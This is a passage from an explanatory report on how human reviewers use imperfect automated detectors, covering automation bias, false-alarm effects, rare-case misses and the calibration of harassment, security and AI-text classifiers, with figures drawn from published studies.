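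Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If the students had behaved the same way regardless of its reliability, the gains and losses would have cancelled out when it mishandled about 20 events in 100. This figure is rough, because people would probably check more if the aid failed that often.

Whether the aid helps overall also depends on how much harm each error does, and the experiment counted every event equally. The aid would have done net harm if each mistake it caused had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each mistake it prevented. That could easily happen in an office. A recruiter who uses an AI-text detector may save some time on every application, but an honest applicant rejected because of a wrong flag loses the chance of a job.

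The comparison with unaided students is less useful in cases like the hypothetical bank, where nobody would read most of the messages without a detector. It fits better when an HR officer could read a conversation after a complaint but checks the detector's flags instead.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

The students who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked, seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. To prevent these errors, an employer can put the other evidence in front of people who don't look at it, but this won't help much with people who look and discount it. Skitka thought that habit would be very difficult to change.

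To separate the two explanations, three further studies gave 200 students written scenarios that they couldn't avoid reading. In one, 70 students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting that engine down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between following the computer and following the gauges 18 times, as the stated reliability of each source (90%, 80% or 50%) and the distance to the nearest airport (near or far) varied. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

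The average was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. However, one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges, which the average didn't show.

The other two scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, also produced averages close to zero. In both, one source recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town.

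This preference for action may explain some of the errors in the simulated flights, where the aid's wrong instructions were to press a button, while the gauge readings usually meant that students should do nothing. A harassment flag creates a similar imbalance, because it prompts the reviewer to act while the rest of an ordinary conversation gives no reason to. But a preference for action can't explain why students missed the events that the aid didn't announce.

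Skitka concluded that the main problem is that people don't look at the gauges. The written scenarios are good evidence that people don't always prefer computers, but they support this conclusion only indirectly. Students who have just read that the gauges are right 90% of the time and the computer 50% have little reason to discount the gauges, and they have no joystick to attend to. Skitka also didn't record where the students in the flights were looking, so some may have glanced at a gauge and followed the aid anyway.

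### How attention drifts away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

In their account, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An HR officer who reviews flags may also have grievance meetings to prepare and managers waiting for replies. Reading a whole conversation takes time from that work, which nobody else will do, while the detector appears to have dealt with the conversation already.

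Experience then makes checking seem less worthwhile. If the detector is usually right, most checks only confirm its flags, and the officer comes to trust it. The officer starts to skip some checks and do others less thoroughly, perhaps reading the highlighted words but not the messages around them. Nothing bad happens, because most of the unchecked flags were right too.

People learn about a detector's mistakes mainly by checking. Suppose 5% of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who checks every flag finds five mistakes in every 100. A reviewer who checks one flag in five finds only one, and if that reviewer assumes the unchecked flags were right, the detector will seem 99% accurate. The detector therefore looks better the less people check it, until somebody else notices the consequences of a mistake.

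People never find out about some of their mistakes. A recruiter who rejects an honest applicant because of an AI-text score will probably not hear from that applicant again. By contrast, a security team can learn of a missed phishing email within hours if an employee reports it.

This happens only when the detector is usually right. At the hypothetical bank, 93% of the flags were false alarms, so reviewers would be unlikely to learn to trust them, but they could easily learn to assume that unflagged cases were fine.

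The simulated flights only partly fit this account. The students were busy with the joystick, and they missed events they would otherwise have seen. But if the aid had freed attention for the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and Skitka found no significant improvement. Students with the aid also didn't find the tasks easier or report making less effort. They underestimated the aid's reliability and still failed to check it. The trust that people learn may be more a habit of where to look than an opinion about how often the aid is right.

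Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, perhaps because practising with an aid that is nearly always right mostly teaches people that they didn't need to check. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can still reduce some errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, a second crew member made no difference, but teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, though not the number of events they missed.

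### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less because a detector is usually right, a more accurate detector should make them check even less. Dell'Acqua modeled this idea mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1. Careful checking guarantees a correct decision but costs the recruiter C, an amount between 0 and ½. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability *p*. A recruiter who decides without checking will be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, while checking gives a value of 1 − C. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

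C < *p* < 1 − C

Suppose a recruiter checks an AI's signal whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%. A recruiter who is 80% sure after seeing the signal will check and get the decision right. One who is 95% sure will accept the signal and be wrong one time in 20. A more accurate AI gives more signals strong enough to accept unchecked. The recruiter always checks a useless AI and doesn't need to check a perfect one, so mistakes happen only with AIs between those extremes. Improving a poor AI can therefore make the decisions that the recruiter and the AI reach together worse.

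The recruiter in this model has good reason to skip a check when a mistake is too unlikely to justify the time checking takes. But checks and mistakes may affect the recruiter and the employer differently. A reviewer who loses an hour reading a long conversation, but loses nothing if an innocent colleague gets a warning, will check less than the employer wants.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether the applicant was good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a correct answer. Each recruiter worked with either no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Those with an AI knew roughly how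 accurate theirs was and had eight practice applications. The last 32 applications counted towards the results.

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application, opened more sections of the CVs and followed the recommendations less often than those with the 85% accurate AI. The AI tools were prediction models that software engineers had written for an earlier study, before today's language models. Their accuracy figures are therefore of little use for judging current products, but the difference in recruiters' effort may still apply.

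The effect on decisions was much smaller. From the published results, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post, worked out how often each group's interview decisions were correct:

| AI the recruiters used | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point difference between the two AI groups is not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant difference only on a ten-point score that also reflected how confident the recruiters were in each decision.

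Recruiters with AI did better on average in the study than those without it, but people sometimes retell the study as evidence that good AI is worse than no AI. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none.

Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have done far better alone. For the recruiters to end up at 74.4%, they must have overruled many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. They put in less effort than the other AI group, but by this measure they followed the AI too little. The model also assumes that careful checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would exist if effort merely improved accuracy. That seems right, but a person's checks are worth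 much less when the person is less accurate than the AI.

The wording of the instructions also weakens the comparison. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that this wording affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the difference in their accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people work less hard alongside an AI they believe is better, but weak evidence that their decisions suffer.

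Lost effort probably matters more in a harassment review than in recruitment. The recruiters had only a CV, which the AI could use better than they could. An HR reviewer can find out things the detector never receives, such as the fact that the junior colleague refused twice in person, so a reviewer who overrules the detector is more likely to be right than a recruiter who overrules the AI.

### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

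In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which medical staff had the right answer and then gave it up. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, including 25 pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. This task is common but hard to do by eye. Participants first made the estimates alone, then repeated the task with the same images at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

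The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The AI's help reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also turned each estimate into a yes-or-no judgement. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the participant's first estimate was on the opposite side of 25% from the AI's, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. Although the AI improved the average estimate, 38 of these switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, while 29 corrected a mistake.

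The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all judgements made with AI, in line with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases each. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance.

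The study also measured anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have seen to pull their own estimate towards it. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the final estimate is 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can fall outside 0 to 1, so Rosbach and colleagues used an adjusted version of the formula and a statistical model. In the model, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

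Averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, so a weight near one half isn't in itself a bias. Their better evidence of bias is that participants still moved towards the AI, though less strongly, on images where its estimate was worse than their own, but participants couldn't be sure which images those were.

A simple failure to look does not easily explain these results. The pathologists' task was to assess the tissue image, so they could hardly avoid seeing it, and many still moved towards the AI's number. They may have examined the image less closely after seeing the number, but nobody measured this.

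Participants felt slightly more confident with the AI's help, and they shifted their judgements further towards the AI's on the images where they felt more confident. More experienced participants shifted less. Dell'Acqua also found that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves. They did better than inexperienced recruiters with the 75% accurate AI but worse with the more accurate ones. In both studies, experience seems to have made people more independent, which helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong.

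### Separating automation bias from ordinary error

A reviewer who recommends a warning over a harmless message that the detector flagged might have misread the message even without the flag. One way to check whether the flag caused the error is to record the reviewer's judgement before and after the detector's output appears.

| Judgement before | Detector | Judgement after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
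| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Possible over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The detector corrected the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer was already mistaken |

The over-reliance rate an employer calculates depends on which judgements it counts. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 harmful changes by all 560 judgements, which gives 7%. But a harmful change is possible only when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. If that had been true of 140 judgements, a number chosen only for illustration, people would have given up a correct answer in 27% of the cases where they could. The 7% figure shows how often harmful changes occurred in that set of images. Dividing by only the cases where a harmful change was possible better measures how easily a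 wrong AI sways people, and is a better way to compare detectors with different error rates.

Some people would also change their minds without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so they couldn't tell how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, so a pathologist who put an image at 24% one week might put it at 26% two weeks later and cross the cutoff by chance. A comparison group would solve this. Suppose reviewers judge 100 cases correctly, then see the detector's wrong output for each and change 25 of their answers to the wrong one. If a similar group judges the same cases twice without the detector and changes 10, about 15 of the 25 changes are due to the detector.

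People asked for a first judgement may then defend it, which may affect the result. Skitka avoided this by giving the same events to two groups of students, one with the aid and one without. That design shows how many extra mistakes the aid causes on average, but not which people would have been right without it.

A test that uses only flagged cases will find commission errors but not omission errors. To measure omissions, an employer has to include real cases that the detector missed and compare how often people notice them when working with and without the detector.

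All of these measures need a correct answer, and for harassment there often isn't one that everybody accepts. An employer could still measure the detector's influence by giving the same conversations to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing a flag to one group. If 60% of that group recommend action and 35% of the other group do, the flag raised the share by roughly 25 percentage points, whoever is right about the messages. Invented conversations would be best, so that the test doesn't put a real employee at risk of a warning.

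## How false alarms and silence change reviewers' behaviour

The aid in Skitka's simulated flights was right 94% of the time. If a compliance reviewer's detector is instead wrong in nine flags out of ten, the reviewer may stop acting on its flags, including the few that are real. The false alarms may also change how much the reviewer trusts the detector when it flags nothing.

### Two kinds of trust

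Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of trusting a detector. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the detector flags one, as when a reviewer recommends an investigation because of a flag. Reliance on silence is acting as if there is no problem when the detector flags nothing, as when an HR officer drops a vague complaint because the system shows no flags.

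In theory, each response should depend on a different number, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain. Once a flag appears, what matters is the chance that it is real, which is the detector's precision. Acting on the flag makes sense if

precision × harm of ignoring a real case > (1 − precision) × harm of acting on a false alarm

When there is no flag, precision is irrelevant. What matters then is the share of unflagged items that are harmless. The two numbers can vary independently, as with these three invented detectors, each of which scans 1,000 messages that include 100 real cases:

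| Detector | Flags | Real cases flagged | Precision | Real cases missed | Unflagged messages that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 | 97.8% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 80% | 60 | 93.7% |
| C | 280 | 84 | 30% | 16 | 97.8% |

Reviewers should take flags from A and B equally seriously, even though B misses three times as many cases as A. They should also trust the absence of a flag from C as much as the absence of one from A, even though 70% of C's flags are false.

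Employers usually change both numbers at once by moving the threshold. When they lower it, reviewers should trust flags less and silence more. At the hypothetical bank, 7% of flags are real and more than 99.99% of unflagged messages are harmless. A perfectly rational reviewer there would be sceptical of flags but have little reason to check unflagged messages at random.

### Testing the theory on 32 students

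Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people separate the two in this way. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 20 practice trials and then 80 test trials, and the gauge left its range in 40 of the test trials.

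One group had no aid, and each of the other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The first aid was perfect, the second caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. With the false-alarm-prone aid, 56% of alarms were real, and there was never a failure when the aid was silent. With the miss-prone aid, every alarm was real, and there was no failure in 56% of the cases when the aid was silent.

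| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The score d′ ("d-prime") measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they report failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had the lowest d′, significantly lower than students with no aid.

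False alarms reduced compliance. After a correct alarm, students whose aid also gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond to real ones slowly or not at all. These students were mostly just slow, and still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, apparently after checking the gauge. An employer would want a reviewer to check, but the checking wasn't very effective, since the students also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

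To measure how much students relied on an aid's silence, Dixon and colleagues looked at their tracking error on the joystick task in the seconds before any alarm or failure. The false-alarm-prone aid's silence was completely reliable, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded an alarm. Their average tracking error was 243, against 98 to 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. They were probably watching the gauge anyway, because false alarms had made them distrust the silence.

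Misses reduced students' reliance on the aid's silence but not their compliance with its alarms, whereas false alarms reduced both. Students with the miss-prone aid also tracked less well, with an average error of 182, but they had good reason to watch the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. They responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

Each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues excluded one student for unusually poor tracking. The students could also adapt easily because they knew in advance which kind of error to expect, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right, and half the trials contained a real failure. A compliance reviewer has none of these advantages. A reviewer who never learns of the detector's misses has no reason to become as watchful as the students with the miss-prone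 aid.

### When a detector makes both kinds of error

Each faulty aid in that experiment made only one kind of error, while real detectors make both. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore gave 60 students cues that could be wrong in either direction. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red cue before an image meant that it probably contained a 3, and a green cue meant that it probably didn't.

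Students' compliance with red cues was much the same whether 75% or 95% of green cues were right. But their reliance on green cues depended on the accuracy of the red ones. They relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of red cues were right, even though 90% of the green cues were right.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, which may partly explain this asymmetry but can't fully explain it here, because every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback. People may be more afraid of missing something, so that any sign of a faulty detector makes them unwilling to trust its silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in people's decisions and response times, but not in their subjective estimates. An employer may therefore not discover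 it by asking reviewers how much they trust the detector.

False alarms don't always do harm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots with an alert for approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the basic alert gave ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts. In another, with different pilots, a lower threshold produced 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots who had more false alarms were much better at recognising conflicts, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also did better on their joystick task. Evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers in some simulator studies complied less with warnings that were often false, while other studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

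A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be acceptable if it means fewer misses. But about 70% of the alerts in the second pilot experiment were real, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where well below 50% are real. In workplace monitoring, more than 90% of alerts are false, which is far outside the range that any of these experiments covered.

### People miss more when real cases are rare

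Rarity makes people miss a larger share of targets, even without an automated detector. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it.

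*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. According to a leading account, people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, because there is nearly always nothing to find.

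The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for office reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people received feedback after every trial, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers of staff messages get little feedback of this kind. The laboratory studies also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with weak effects may have gone unpublished.

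When harassment is rare, the opposite effect might even occur, because a reviewer often has to decide where harassment begins rather than spot a clear target such as a knife in a suitcase. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees serious harassment might similarly start to escalate mild rudeness. So the low-prevalence effect is a good reason to worry about missed threats or plain sexual demands, but it's less clear what happens with borderline remarks.

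### How a reviewer comes to dismiss a true flag

Suppose the employer in the earlier example lowers its threshold to 0.3, so that the detector flags the sales manager's dinner invitation, which scored 0.4. The reviewer reaches it after dozens of false alarms set off by jokes, quotations and arguments about football. On its own, the message looks harmless. The reviewer has learned from past flags to doubt the detector, and wants more evidence because real cases are rare. Closing the alert takes a few seconds, while asking the colleague about it could take an afternoon.

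For a reviewer, the relevant measure of how rare real cases are is the detector's precision, the share of alerts in the queue that are real. At the hypothetical bank, reviewers who closed every alert unread would be right 93% of the time, so a manager who judged them by accuracy might think they were doing well.

The reviewers' mistakes add to the detector's:

share of real cases found = detector's recall × share of true flags that reviewers accept

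If the bank's reviewers wrongly closed true flags at a rate of 30%, borrowed from Wolfe's searches, they would dismiss 132 of the 440 real cases flagged. The detector misses another 110, so the detector and reviewers together would find 56% of the real cases, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise a recall of 80%.

At the bank's lower threshold, the detector flags 495 real cases instead of 440, but also raises ten times as many false alarms. If the extra false alarms led reviewers to dismiss more than 38% of those real cases, up from 30%, the bank would find fewer of them than at the higher threshold.

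Something like this seems to have happened in a South Korean hospital. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared colonoscopies in 3,047 patients, some done with one of two AI systems that mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In separate tests, both systems had detected every growth, but one wrongly marked 3.2% of harmless material and the other 0.6%. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 44.3% of patients without AI, 43.4% with the system that gave more false alarms and 50.4% with the other.

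Doctors using the noisier system were also more likely to remove tissue that turned out not to be a true lesion. False alarms can therefore lead people to act wrongly on some flags while overlooking real cases. The noisier system's false marks also tended to stay on the screen longer, so their number alone may not explain the result. Still, the result is good evidence from real work that two detectors with the same recall can differ greatly in how much they help their users.

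Asking several reviewers to vote may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer recognises a real case with probability *p*, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

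*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When three reviewers judge an alert independently, a majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to recognise a real case only if each reviewer has a better than 50% chance of recognising it. If each has a 40% chance, the majority has a 35% chance. An employer that wants to catch more cases could let any one reviewer escalate an alert, but that would also let more false alarms through.

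### What security analysts do with real alerts

Security analysts face some of the worst ratios of real cases to false alarms. In one large security operations centre (the team that handles a company's security alerts), only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). The volume of false alarms leads to alert fatigue, in which people have more alerts than they can properly investigate and become less attentive to each. Fatigue differs from the cry-wolf effect because someone who still believes the alerts matter can be too tired or busy to read them.

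Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six past cases from their own security operations centre in German-speaking Europe. Four were false alarms and two were real threats. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. They classified the cases correctly in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a correct explanation in only 22. Three of the 12 analysts mistook one of the real threats, an infected computer trying to contact an attacker's server, for a false alarm.

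Many analysts said information was missing, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the company's equipment database. One of the weakest performers finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields, and was very confident. One explanation was only "action was prevented, it is OK". Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly judged by intuition. This may work well for familiar false alarms, but when the intuition is wrong, a colleague has little to check.

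The study doesn't establish that false alarms caused the wrong dismissals, because it didn't compare analysts who had experienced different false alarm rates. A third of its cases were real, and the analysts knew researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. There seems to be no similar field study of people who review staff messages for harassment.

### Why a quieter detector can win trust while missing more

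An employer with an exhausted review team will want fewer false alarms. A better detector can reduce them without missing more cases, as in the colonoscopy study. The employer can also reduce them by raising the detector's threshold or setting it to ignore certain messages, but then it will miss more cases.

If the bank moved to its higher threshold, reviewers would immediately notice that false alarms had fallen by 90%, but they would not see that missed cases had risen from 110 to 275 a day. The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues suggests that higher precision makes people more willing to trust silence as well as flags, but silence would be less reliable at the higher threshold.

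This could affect an HR officer who receives a vague complaint about a message. At the original threshold, the absence of a flag lowered a 50% chance of harassment to about 17%, but at the higher threshold it should lower it only to about 33%. Even so, an officer who has come to trust the detector now that it flags fewer messages may be more willing to drop the complaint. A detector with frequent false alarms might even protect against this mistake, because reviewers would give little weight to the absence of a flag.

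Exclusions can have the same effect more gradually. If the sales team keeps setting off alerts with jokes about killing the competition, an administrator might exclude its channel from monitoring. The system can then no longer flag the sales manager's messages there.

In computer security, Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a large public library of rules for detecting attacks. Its maintainers added exclusions, which silence false alarms, 5.4 times for every time they withdrew one, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and U point out that someone has to add an exclusion when false alarms appear, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. The library doesn't record the attacks that the rules then missed, so the harm is unknown. Harassment detectors may work differently, but an employer that silences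 false alarms one at a time faces the same incentives.

### When training data make a rare problem look common

Some false alarms arise because the detector was trained on data in which the problem was much more common than in practice. For example, a harassment classifier may be trained on a set of messages, half of which are harassment, and then used in an office where only one message in 10,000 is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested how this kind of imbalance affects the people who use a classifier.

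Researchers asked 46 people in Britain, mostly without medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were very common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants made a first diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Each worked through 60 patients with an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with one trained on data that were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

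| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 58% | 75% |

People using the unbalanced AI were better at resisting wrong advice but ignored nearly all the correct advice that could have helped them. They may have noticed that the AI kept suggesting dengue and started ignoring its advice, as a reviewer might with a detector that keeps flagging jokes.

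Even so, the AI seems to have influenced participants. Compared with the balanced AI, its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. At the start, they chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should, but they chose it more often as the session went on, even before seeing the AI's answer. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as growing base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. If reviewers react in the same way, a detector that over-flags could lead them both to dismiss correct flags and to overestimate how common harassment is.

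This part of the evidence is weak. The sample was small, the patients were synthetic, and the analyses of base-rate neglect were exploratory, so they need to be repeated with new participants. The unbalanced set also contained more dengue cases, which could explain some of the extra dengue answers. The drop in people's use of correct advice is more convincing because it was large and the researchers had registered that test in advance. But people have good reason to be wary of an AI that is right only half the time, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in professional reviewers.

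## Overconfidence in the detector and in one's own judgement

Whether a reviewer should overrule a detector depends on how often each is right, and overconfidence can distort that comparison in three ways. A classifier may give scores that overstate how often it is right, so weak flags look strong. A buyer may believe an accuracy claim that doesn't hold for the employer's own text, and everyone who uses the product may then trust it too much. A reviewer may also overrate their own ability and dismiss a correct flag.

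### What a score of 98% means

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement is right. If a detector of AI-written text is well calibrated, about 80% of the letters it scores at 0.8 are AI-written, and about 98% of those it scores at 0.98. An employer can check this only on letters whose authorship it already knows. In this invented example, a detector has flagged 1,000 such letters:

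| Average score | Letters | Number AI-written | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 0.98 | 700 | 595 | 85% |

Letters with higher scores are more likely to be AI-written, so the scores are useful. But a recruiter who read 0.98 as a probability would expect humans to have written 14 of the 700 letters in the last row, when they actually wrote 105.

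Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group items by score, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all items × |share correct − average confidence|)

Here that is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 13, or 11.6 percentage points.

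Some real classifiers are worse calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, classifiers that screen what people write to chatbots and what chatbots reply. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on users' messages and 11.4 points on replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The error also varied greatly with the text. Llama-Guard's, for example, was 9 points on one set of messages and 68 on another. High accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration. WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.93 on messages written to trick chatbots, but its calibration error on them was 35 points.

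These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was built for office chat. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Employers mostly buy commercial products, so they should ask the vendor what a score means before letting anyone act on it.

Detectors of AI-written text can be well calibrated on familiar material. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a detector built on the language model RoBERTa had calibration errors of 0.2 to 3.3 points on four kinds of text from a standard benchmark. But *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), which studied the effects of changes in AI-generated text over time, found a RoBERTa detector overconfident. The two detectors were trained differently, so the results aren't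 directly comparable, but they fit the general pattern that good calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

Scores can also be too low on unfamiliar text. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs written by leading AI models, a kind of text that Pangram's own evaluation excludes. Pangram's labels caught only 36% of them. A new threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human passages in the test, caught 88% using the same scores. Pangram's scores could distinguish most of the AI proofs from human writing, but only with a lower threshold than the one used for text such as essays.

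Even a detector that was perfectly calibrated in testing can give misleading scores if AI writing is rarer among the employer's applicants than it was in the test. The correction is easiest in odds:

corrected odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of AI writing among applicants / odds of AI writing in the test)

A score of 0.98 implies odds of 49 to 1 that a letter is AI-written. If half the test letters were AI-written but only 5% of the applicants' letters are, the corrected odds are 49 × (1/19), or about 2.6 to 1. The chance that the letter is AI-written is then 72%, assuming the applicants' letters otherwise resemble those in the test.

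Some tools give a percentage that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, as an additional model from Huang and colleagues does. On such a tool, 98% would mean that AI wrote nearly all of the letter, but that estimate could be quite uncertain.

Calibrated confidence scores would let an employer automate the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested this with a classifier that sorts reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-written and AI-refined. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. *Sem-Detect* describes this as good calibration, but the two averages show only that the classifier was less confident, on average, when it was wrong. Its confidence was at least 0.80 on 79% of the reviews, and it classified those with 94.7% accuracy. The other 21% would go to people, which helps only if they classify those reviews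 more accurately than the classifier does.

### The detector advertised as 98% accurate

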